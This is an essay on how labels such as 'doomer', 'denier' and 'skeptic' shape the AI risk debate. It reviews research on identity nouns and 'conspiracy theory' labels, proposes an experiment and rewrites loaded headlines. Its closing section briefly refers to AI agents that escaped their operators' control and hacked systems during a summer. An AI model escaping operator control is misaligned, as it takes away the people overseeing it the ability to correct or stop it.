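Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji adapted the method for college students in 2004 and found similar results, according to Foroni and Rothbart (2011). Adults seem to react in the same way to nouns that describe them. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) explain in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* that people who say "I am a basketball fan" rate their interest as stronger and more lasting than people who say "I watch basketball a lot" do.

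If these results carry over, readers told that the imaginary computer scientist "is a doomer" will be more confident that she will still be worried in ten years than readers told that she "puts extinction at 20%". The first group may also picture someone more extreme. Foroni and Rothbart suggest that nouns encourage people to think in separate categories and to represent each one by an extreme example instead of an average member. Readers may think of Eliezer Yudkowsky when they see "doomer", even when the word refers to someone who puts extinction at 20%.

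General statements about a group can have a similar effect. In experiments about an invented group called Zarpies, children and adults heard sentences like "Zarpies love to eat flowers". The participants tended to conclude that most Zarpies love eating flowers, that Zarpies would grow up to love it in any environment, and that no individual Zarpie could love crackers instead. These beliefs lasted at least several days. Newspaper sentences that begin "Doomers want" have the same form as the sentences about Zarpies.

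However, people in these experiments knew almost nothing else about Rose or the Zarpies. A reader who knows that the scientist halved her estimate last year can judge how fixed her views are much better from that than from a noun.

### "Be a voter"

People who complain that "doomer" turns a belief into an identity also assume that a noun can change the behavior of the person it describes. Researchers have argued for years about whether nouns have this effect on voting.

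In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues published three experiments in which people answered ten questions about an upcoming election. Some people got questions about being "a voter", such as how important it was to be one, and others got the same questions about voting. In the first experiment, with 34 people, the noun wording raised average interest in registering from 3.4 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. In the other two experiments, the researchers checked official records to see who had voted. Gerber's team later ran similar experiments with many more people.

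| Election | People who got either wording | Turnout, "voter" | Turnout, "voting" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% | +14 |
| 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% | +11 |
| 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% | −1 |
| 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% | −3 |

The effects in California and New Jersey would be very large if real. Gerber and colleagues note that a single nonpartisan mailing typically raises turnout by about half a percentage point, and phone calls from volunteers by only about three points. The samples were also small, and in California the difference in turnout between the groups amounted to about six people.

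In the 2014 primaries, Gerber and colleagues asked the questions by telephone. People who heard the noun "voter" gave more favorable answers about voting on seven of the ten questions, but they were no more likely to vote. A much shorter, ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either set of questions.

Bryan's team objected that few people care about being a voter in an election that hardly anyone notices, and that nearly half of those primaries were uncontested. Gerber's team tried again in 2015, in three elections for governor and one for mayor of Houston, and again reported no effect.

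Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalyzed the 2015 data and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that Gerber's team had included people who answered on Election Day, when many had probably voted already, and had adjusted for so many overlapping variables that a few participants could sway the result. Across 270 analyses that they considered reasonable, the median estimate was that the noun raised turnout by 3.6 points. An increase of that size would be valuable to a campaign, but it is at most about a third of the original effect.

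*Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) reports the 2016 experiment, which was meant to answer Bryan's objections. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and ran the experiment in an online survey the day before the presidential election. Turnout was slightly lower in the "voter" group than in the "voting" group or among 541 people who answered questions about shopping. The usual margin of error for the difference between "voter" and "voting" runs from about seven points lower to one point higher, which excludes even the 3.6 points from the reanalysis. In the three most competitive states, where Bryan's theory predicts the largest effect, the "voter" group was 0.8 points ahead, but the margin of error there is wide enough that the true difference could still be 3.6 points.

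Overall, the noun probably has little or no effect on voting. This makes it less likely that calling the scientist a doomer would, by itself, stop her from lowering her estimate. The evidence is far from conclusive, because a ten-question survey takes a few minutes, while someone who calls herself a doomer may hear the word from friends every day for years.

"Doomer" is also much less flattering than "voter". Bryan said in National Geographic's *The power of nouns* that a noun has to describe an identity people want. His team had begun trying an unwelcome one, "energy hog", hoping people would save energy to avoid it, but had not yet got it to work. If unwelcome nouns work this way, "doomer" might push people away from high concern instead of fixing them in it. Some people complain that the word is both an insult and a trap, but those two effects would then work against each other, and the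 result would depend on which was stronger.

### Calling a claim a "conspiracy theory"

The best evidence about hostile labels comes from research on the phrase "conspiracy theory", which people mostly use for views they don't share, as they do "doomer". In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood expected the phrase to make claims less believable but found that it didn't.

In Wood's first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw the claims described as "conspiracy theories", others as "ideas". Fifteen claims were speculative, for example that the government carries out terrorist attacks on its own soil and disguises its role. These averaged 2.46 under either name. Five claims described real conspiracies, including the government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. These averaged 3.34 when called conspiracy theories and 3.23 when called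 ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal for his second experiment. He showed 802 Americans a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money for its reelection campaign. The headline mentioned either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". Readers rated how believable the accusations were on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.81 and 4.89 respectively. The difference is about 0.07 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

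Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated Wood's first experiment with 170 Americans. They also asked the participants whether other people would ridicule the claims, dismiss them or take them seriously. The label made no reliable difference to any of the answers.

One possible explanation is that people supply the label themselves. When Douglas and colleagues asked participants which word they had seen, 42 of those who had read about "ideas" remembered "conspiracy theories". Only one person made the opposite mistake. But leaving these 43 people out did not reveal any effect of the label, so this can't be the whole explanation.

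Douglas and colleagues then tested whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 students at a British university, those who believed a claim less were slightly more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory. The correlations were −0.17 and −0.22 for two sets of claims, so belief accounted for 3–5% of the variation in labeling.

A later experiment found a stronger pattern. In it, 151 Americans read either fairly plausible claims or less plausible versions of them. For example, the more plausible version of one claim was that North Korea had hijacked the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 and the Malaysian government knew it. The less plausible version was that the government was covering up that a black hole had swallowed the plane. People were more likely to call the less plausible claims conspiracy theories. Which version they read accounted for 16% of the variation in their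 answers about the claims, and 24% of the variation in their answers about calling believers "conspiracy theorists".

This supports the idea that people choose the label because they already disbelieve the claim. But blaming a black hole is also stranger than blaming North Korea, and some people may call any bizarre claim a "conspiracy theory", whether or not they believe it. A listener who knows that disbelievers use the label may infer that the speaker is one and discount what he says as biased. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is another reason the label doesn't persuade anyone.

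The phrase "conspiracy theory" may have more effect when its use is more insulting. In a later survey, 1,000 American adults each rated one of three statements about President Kennedy's assassination. People who read only that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone gave this belief an average of 6.25 out of 10. Those who read that the "conspiracy theory", in quotation marks, was justified gave it 6.22. Those who read that the "unjustified belief" in other conspirators was "just another conspiracy theory" gave it 4.78.

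That is a large drop, but the last statement changed more than the label. It described the belief as unjustified, which also meant that people had to disagree with the statement to support the theory. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would have lowered the average even without the word "conspiracy".

### Calling a person a "conspiracy theorist"

"Conspiracy theory" describes a claim, whereas "doomer" describes a person. Wood suspected that "conspiracy theorist" might do more harm than "conspiracy theory", because films often make conspiracies exciting but usually portray the people who believe in them as unbalanced and paranoid. Some people in his Canadian article took the accusations seriously and demanded an investigation, but he measured what readers thought of the accusations, not of those people.

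Some indirect evidence supports Wood's suspicion. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* cites research in which people tended to see conspiracy believers as gullible, naive, crazy and dishonest. Those findings don't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the beliefs. Research on diagnoses comes closer to doing so. According to Wood, trainee teachers judge a student's behavior much more harshly when they learn that the student has been diagnosed with oppositional defiant disorder.

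People called conspiracy theorists make some of the same complaints as people called doomers. In interviews for *Beyond “Monologicality”?*, they said the label lumped sensible doubts together with wild stories and drew attention from the argument to the believer's credibility, and one called it "a weapon to close down the conversation".

A label could keep people quiet without changing their minds. Douglas and colleagues describe an experiment in which French internet users had to write texts either defending or criticizing conspiracy theories about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The defenders were more afraid of social exclusion than the critics. If "doomer" has a similar stigma at an AI company, a researcher there might keep her 20% estimate of the risk to herself, and surveys of her colleagues' beliefs would not reveal the problem.

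### How far this applies to "doomer" and "denier"

None of these experiments used "doomer", "denier" or any other name from the AI debate. The results about nouns probably apply best to these names, because they involved ordinary habits and preferences and appeared in both children and adults. Calling someone a "doomer" is very likely to make their view seem more permanent, at least to readers who know little else about that person.

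The results about hostile labels apply less well. They suggest that a reader who sees the full argument will judge it about the same whatever the headline calls its author. But many people see "doomer" in a headline or short post with no argument, so they have only the name to judge by.

Different hostile names may also have different effects. Douglas and colleagues point out that calling a story "fake news" does seem to immediately affect whether people believe it. "Fake news" means that the story is false, while a conspiracy theory can turn out to be right, as Watergate did. "Doomer" resembles "conspiracy theory", since a doomer could be right. "Denier" is closer to "fake news" because it implies that the person is rejecting something true, so it may damage an argument more than "doomer" does.

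### An experiment that would test the names directly

Researchers could give people the same argument and change only the description of its author. In one article, the author would argue that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Researchers would describe the author as "an AI doomer", "an AI safety researcher" or just "a person". In another article, the author would argue that the chance is only 0.1%, and the description would be "an AI risk denier", "an AI researcher" or "a person". Each participant would read one article with one description.

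The labels must include "a person". Readers might trust the safety researcher more than the doomer because the job title impresses them, not because the insult puts them off. Comparing each hostile name with "a person" making the same argument avoids this problem, and it means the two arguments don't have to be equally good.

People who object to the names and people who think them harmless would expect different answers.

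| Question for readers | If the names do harm | If the names only describe |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing is the argument? | Less convincing from a "doomer" or "denier" than from "a person" | No difference |
| How carefully does the author reason? | Less carefully | No difference |
| Would the author change their mind if the evidence changed? | Less likely | No difference |
| A week later, what probability did the author give? | Readers remember the doomer's 20% as higher and the denier's 0.1% as zero | Readers make the same mistakes about "a person" |

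The conspiracy theory experiments suggest that readers would find an argument equally convincing whatever its author was called, but would think less of an author called a doomer or a denier. That would still matter, because editors and politicians have to decide whom to listen to before they hear the arguments.

The experiment would also show which name is harsher, which Zvi Mowshowitz's readers disagreed about. If "denier" lowered an author's ratings twice as much as "doomer" did, using the two as a pair would favor people with high concern.

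Researchers could separate the effect of a noun from the effect of an insult by describing each author as either "an AI worrier" or "someone who worries about AI". The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so if readers thought the "AI worriers" were less likely to change their minds, the noun would probably be the cause.

The experiment would need about 2,400 people, or 400 in each of the six main groups, to detect a difference of 20% of a standard deviation, as Wood aimed to do. Detecting a difference of 10% would take about 9,400 people in total. A sample of 2,400 may be too small, since Field found that even a whole text about AI made no significant difference to experts' opinions.

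Many participants wouldn't have seen "doomer" before and would have to guess its meaning from "doom". The researchers should also recruit people who follow the AI debate and report their answers separately. If Nunberg is right that "doomer" is insulting because of its association with the people who say it, participants who follow the debate should react to it more strongly than newcomers.

To test whether a name makes people slower to change their own minds, researchers could ask people who are very concerned about AI risk to write a paragraph beginning either "I am an AI worrier" or "I worry about AI", then show them good evidence that the risk is lower than they think. If the name has this effect, those who wrote "I am an AI worrier" should lower their estimates less than the others. The voting experiments suggest that one paragraph would make little difference, so researchers could also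 ask some participants to use the noun for several months.

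## What a neutral label must do, and how the candidates compare

People who propose names for the camps seldom explain what they want from a name. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post, is an exception. It divided the debate into boosters, doomers and a third group, who worry most about what the powerful will do with AI. Some of this group, such as the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, worry about large technology companies, and others, such as the writer Michael Lind, worry about China. In a comment on the post, its author wrote that a name for the third group should be short, ideally one word, should convey that its members put present or near-term harms ahead of distant ones, and should be unlikely to offend them.

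A reader objected that "realist" and "pragmatist" prejudge the issue. "Realist" implies someone who sees things as they are, so anyone who disagrees must be mistaken. The author replied that the two names were the least bad options, and described trying to build an acronym from "skeptical", "accountable", "fair" and "ethical" without finding one that seemed right. The author's criteria didn't rule out names that prejudge the issue because they protected only the people being named, and few people mind being called realistic.

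People with very different views also adopt a flattering name like "realist", which makes it less useful as a description. *An AI Realist Manifesto* calls its position "a third more reasonable thing", and its writer thinks AI is dangerous but unlikely to improve in sudden leaps. Salvaggio, a "skeptical realist", compares a conference on the threat of AGI to a church service for someone else's faith. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also consider themselves realists, and they expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

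The reader who objected to "realist" suggested "mundane-ist", for people who think AI raises the same worries as any other new technology. That at least describes a belief, but it isn't a word and makes the belief sound dull. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had similar trouble with "normal". After publishing "AI as Normal Technology", they had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they didn't mean "nothing to see here". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects.

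### Nine requirements

A name for one side of a dispute has to satisfy more than the three criteria in that comment.

1. It states a belief that someone can check. Otherwise nobody can show that it is wrong about a person. A writer can test a label by asking what the person would have to say for it to stop fitting. For "puts extinction at 20%" the answer is any other figure, while for "doomer" it depends on who is speaking.

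2. It doesn't presuppose who is right. The test is to imagine that the other side wins the argument. If AI turns out to be harmless, it will still be true that the imaginary computer scientist put extinction at 20%, but it will look silly to have called the people who doubted the danger "deniers".

3. It implies nothing about how well the person reasons. Bentham noticed that a favorable adjective can rescue some unflattering nouns but not others. People can speak of "honest ambition", but "honest gluttony" sounds like a contradiction. The adjective to try here is "careful". A careful doomer is a little surprising, and a careful denier is hard to imagine. For flattering names the adjective to try is "careless", which goes badly with "realist".

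4. The people it names would accept it. Pinker (1994), in *The Game of the Name*, wrote that respect means treating people as they wish to be treated, "beginning with names". He wondered why the *Los Angeles Times*, which had just banned or restricted some 150 words and phrases, apparently hadn't consulted the people it was protecting. Many deaf people, for example, insisted on "deaf" rather than "individuals who cannot hear". The test is to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, tell readers not to take them for "AI skeptics".

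5. It shows as much respect as the name for the other side. To test a pair, put both names in one sentence and see whether a stranger can guess which side the writer is on. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) and Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) use a pair that passes, because both names are rude. So equal respect, which Zvi Mowshowitz asked for, isn't enough. (The eNCA story also mentions "a cautious middle", which is where most readers would like to think they are.)

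6. It covers the right people. The way to find out is to try it on hard cases such as Emily Bender, Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides. One reader of the three-sided proposal, who works on climate change, was "a little bit doomer and a little bit accelerationist". This reader thought AI might end the world, but worried that people might not be able to deal with the climate without it.

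7. It keeps probability, concern and policy apart. Suppose two people both put extinction at 10%, and one wants a ban on advanced AI while the other wants to build it faster. A label for a probability should fit both of them and a label for a policy should fit only one. If it isn't clear which of these a label does, readers will guess.

8. It is short enough for people to use. A writer can see whether it fits in a headline, and whether anyone would say it twice in one conversation.

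9. It is likely to stay neutral. Nobody can test this in advance, and the history of polite words is discouraging.

### The euphemism treadmill

Pinker named the "euphemism treadmill", a process that Sharon Henderson Taylor had called the "euphemism cycle" in 1974, according to Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill*. People adopt a polite new word for something they find distasteful. Their feelings about the thing don't change, so the new word gradually picks up the old connotation, and they need another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", which gave way to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". The same can happen even to medical terms. "Moron" was once a clinical term that replaced "feebleminded", according to Cambridge University Press' *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020).

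If every newspaper replaced "doomer" with "AI-concerned", people who find the fears ridiculous would still find them ridiculous, and within a few years "the AI-concerned" might sound much as "doomer" does now. Pinker also pointed out that replacing a word makes people who miss the change seem prejudiced when they are only out of date. For example, a reporter who wrote "doomer" in 2030 without knowing it had been replaced might get angry letters.

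The linguist John McWhorter thinks the process is healthy as well as inevitable. *McWhorter on the euphemism treadmill* quotes him arguing that thought changes more slowly than words and eventually catches up with them, so people should expect to renew their euphemisms regularly. That is a good reason to keep looking for better names, but not to expect any of them to last.

Pinker thought that names for minorities would stop changing once people had achieved equality and mutual respect. If the same is true of names for people who hold an opinion, a lasting polite name for people who fear AI would be a sign that their opponents had come to respect them, and no choice of word could produce that respect by itself.

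Phrases that describe a view probably resist the euphemism treadmill better than names do. Pinker observed that people soon stop noticing the parts of a familiar word, as hardly anyone who says "breakfast" thinks about breaking a fast. "Doomer" could therefore remain an insult long after people stopped connecting it with a belief about doom. But "people who think AI could cause human extinction" has no fixed wording to pick up a bad connotation, since the next writer will phrase it slightly differently, and listeners have to pay attention to the words to understand it. A hostile speaker can still make it sound insulting through tone of voice.

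### When the requirements conflict

The most common conflict is between brevity and precision. The Associated Press faced it in its 2015 advice on climate coverage. Seth Borenstein, an AP science reporter who helped with the change, preferred the phrase "those who reject mainstream climate science" because it was more precise. That phrase didn't fit in a headline, so the AP offered "doubters" as shorthand, according to Inside Climate News' *AP Styles ‘Deniers’ into ‘Doubters,’ Creating Newsroom Skeptics*.

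Publications sometimes choose a longer phrase over a short label. In 2013 the AP dropped "illegal immigrant" in favor of phrases such as "living in or entering a country illegally", as Colford recalls in *An addition to AP Stylebook entry on global warming*. In other cases no short neutral word exists, as Bentham found with the desire to be well thought of.

Letting people name themselves can conflict with neutrality. The two sides of the American abortion debate call themselves "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and each name implies that the other side is against something good. The AP instead writes "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights". A reasonable compromise is to let people veto a name without requiring others to use the one they prefer. Somebody could abuse this by vetoing every name, but they would find it hard to object to being quoted accurately.

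Which requirement matters most depends on what the label is for. Survey researchers need groups with exact boundaries and have room to define them, so precision should matter more than brevity. Many choose catchy names anyway. YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* divides the public into "AI optimists" (37%), "AI abstainers" (34%) and the "AI ignorant" (29%), though people in the last group would probably object to that name.

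*California AI Compass* sorts Californians into five groups: the Cautiously Disengaged (30%), Hopeful Regulators (23%), Alarmed Populists (19%), and Market Optimists and Pragmatic Skeptics (14% each). It describes both the Pragmatic Skeptics and the Alarmed Populists as "concerned and persuadable", but the Skeptics' name is a compliment, while the Populists' suggests a mob. The groups are difficult to name because no short phrase could convey everything that defines them. Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* explains that the researchers grouped people by their values, their fears and the stories they trust.

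Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had an easier task in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, because their two groups of forecasters differed mainly in how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was by 2100. They called the groups "AI skeptic" and "AI concerned". One skeptic put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when writing about the other group, and explained, "I consider that I'm risk concerned". "Lower-estimate group" and "higher-estimate group" would have avoided this objection.

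Reporters have less space than researchers, and their readers haven't seen any definitions. Philip Corbett, who oversaw language and style at the *New York Times*, told Inside Climate News that on contentious topics it is often better to use a variety of accurate terms and, where possible, to be specific about a particular person's views. Borenstein recommended explaining politicians' positions in their own words. A headline can usually name a person or a claim instead of a camp, as in "Researcher Quits Anthropic, Warning of Extinction".

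When opponents argue, it matters most that both accept the names, because otherwise they will end up arguing about the names. A loose word that both accept is better than an exact one that one of them resents. Two people writing to each other may not need a label at all, since they can say "you". Avoiding labels doesn't guarantee good manners, though. Alexander credited Steven Pinker with a "trademark reasonable and charitable style" and, one paragraph later, called his writing on AI dishonorable.

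### Ten candidates

| Candidate | Belief it conveys | What else it suggests | Would the people it names accept it? | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Catastrophe is plausible, probable or inevitable, depending on the speaker | Fatalism or hysteria | Some do, but many object | None agreed |
| Denier | AI risk is small or imaginary | Refusal to face evidence | Hardly ever | "Alarmist", which is about as rude |
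| Skeptic | Doubt about AI's power, its dangers or its makers | Careful thought | Often | "Believer", which sounds religious |
| Optimist | AI will go well in some respect | A cheerful temperament | Often | "Pessimist", which is less flattering |
| Accelerationist | AI should advance faster | Enthusiasm, or recklessness | Members of the movement do | No settled polite noun |
| Fractionalist | p(doom) is below 2% | Very little | Few have heard of it | "Wary", "alarmed" and "grim" |
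| Dismisser | Nobody should worry about existential risk from AI | Too little thought | Probably not | "Worrier" |
| Unconcerned | There is no need to worry, but about what is unclear | Complacency | Some would, but critics of AI wouldn't | "Concerned", which sounds more responsible |
| People with low concern | A risk, which the writer has to name, deserves little worry | Slight complacency | Probably, if the writer names the risk | "People with high concern" |
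| A phrase stating the view, such as "thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction" | The one it states | Almost nothing | Yes, if it is accurate | The same kind of phrase for the opposite view |

"AI risk skeptic" is a much better label than "skeptic" alone. In the discussion of *What's in a Name?*, one participant thought it was clear, and the post's author agreed that it was far more precise than "AI optimist".

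"Doomer" is even vaguer than the table shows. According to AISafety.info, people occasionally apply it to the idea that AI is doomed to remain incapable, which would be a reason not to fear AI.

A phrase stating the view does best on every requirement except brevity, but only if the writer states the view accurately. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". The blogger paddo gave the deadline as the end of this decade, about six years sooner. "Doomer" would have hidden the discrepancy because it doesn't include a date.

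### "Unconcerned" and "low concern"

"Unconcerned" can mean either "not worried" or "indifferent". It suggests complacency only if the listener thinks the danger is real, so a man unconcerned about a smell of gas sounds foolish, while one unconcerned about his horoscope sounds sensible. The two sides disagree about whether the danger from AI is real.

The word also does not allow for degrees, so it is false of many people who think extinction is unlikely. Many of the skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues found their own forecasts of catastrophe worryingly high, though these were far below the other group's. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance.

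Over the next 1,000 years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the concerned group. "Unconcerned" is therefore not a reasonable name for the skeptics. Even "low concern" may be wrong for some of them, who seem to give a low estimate but still think the risk deserves costly precautions.

"Low concern" at least allows for degrees, and careful wording, including the choice of preposition, can reduce its other faults. "Low concern for human extinction" sounds callous, as if the person wouldn't mind, whereas "low concern about existential risk from AI" suggests that she doesn't expect it to happen.

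"Low concern" still sounds somewhat complacent, because people admire concern in matters of safety. A factory manager with low concern about fire sounds negligent, even if neither the building nor its contents can burn. Giving the reason helps, as in "people with low concern about existential risk from AI, because they expect to be able to switch it off". This is too long for most purposes, but a writer needs to say it only once.

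A more serious fault is that both terms can hide concern about other harms. The self-described skeptic who wrote *AI Doomer Doublethink* says that AI is harming people "RIGHT NOW", and his list includes invented cases in court filings and cameras that misread license plates. Calling him unconcerned about AI would be badly wrong. Many people may also care more about other harms than about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

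AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns of an "illusion of neutrality", in which a focus on humanity's survival seems impartial because almost everyone agrees that survival is important, but directs attention toward imagined catastrophes. Even carefully worded labels could have the same effect if they sort everyone by high or low concern about extinction. A newspaper using such labels would describe a mother who campaigns against chatbots for children as someone with low concern.

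The objection is a good reason not to use these terms in general coverage of AI, where extinction is one subject among many. It is much weaker in discussions of extinction, where people need a way to refer to those who think it unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor are a useful test case. Keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard to them, so "low concern about losing control of AI" may be a fair label. "Low concern about AI" would not be, because they worry about effects that nobody can foresee, such as the harm that flattering chatbots have already done to some users.

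### Two loaded sentences rewritten

Wennerberg begins a post about a new forecast with the sentence "The AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines." A neutral version would be:

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, now expects AI to match the abilities of an AI company's employees in 2027 if progress stays on its current path.

The group's name replaces "the AI prophets" because a prophet relies on revelation, while a forecaster can be right or wrong for reasons that other people can examine. It also drops "the", which implies that everyone who fears AI made the same prediction. It omits "of doom" because the forecast is about what AI will be able to do. The group thinks that people would be "in a very bad position" if AI then improved itself uncontrollably, but that is a separate claim and needs its own sentence.

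The new version also gives the date instead of reporting that the group "updated" it. Saying that prophets updated their timelines suggests a doomsday sect that sets a new date each time the old one passes. An editor with more room should add the group's previous forecast, so that readers can see which way it moved.

Wennerberg isn't especially hostile, and presumes that AI safety researchers mean what they say and that the industry hasn't compromised them. But he might find the new sentence too dry. He complains that such people obscure the threat with qualifiers, and credits protesters for a poster that reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The poster is clear, but it leaves out the probability. A writer can be clear and include the probability without using loaded names or boring most readers. For example, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, thinks there is perhaps a 20%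 chance that within a year AI will have killed you, enslaved you or otherwise put an end to your normal life.

For the other side, the headline in The Nation in September 2026 was "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers". It is harder to rewrite, because "AI risk" could refer to the summer's hacking by AI agents or to human extinction. A neutral writer has to choose one:

> People who said AI agents couldn't escape their operators' control were wrong.

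> This summer's escapes should worry people who think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

Both versions replace "deniers" with a description of what the people believe, which removes the accusation that they refuse to face the evidence. They also drop "time has run out", which sounds like a threat and doesn't explain what has happened. The sentence about extinction mentions the escapes instead, and "should" marks its claim as the writer's opinion.

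Both versions are harsh. The one about control is more damaging than the original headline, because the operators have admitted that the escapes happened. The one about extinction makes a claim that the people it criticizes could dispute, by pointing out that the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. About all they could say to the original headline is that they aren't deniers.
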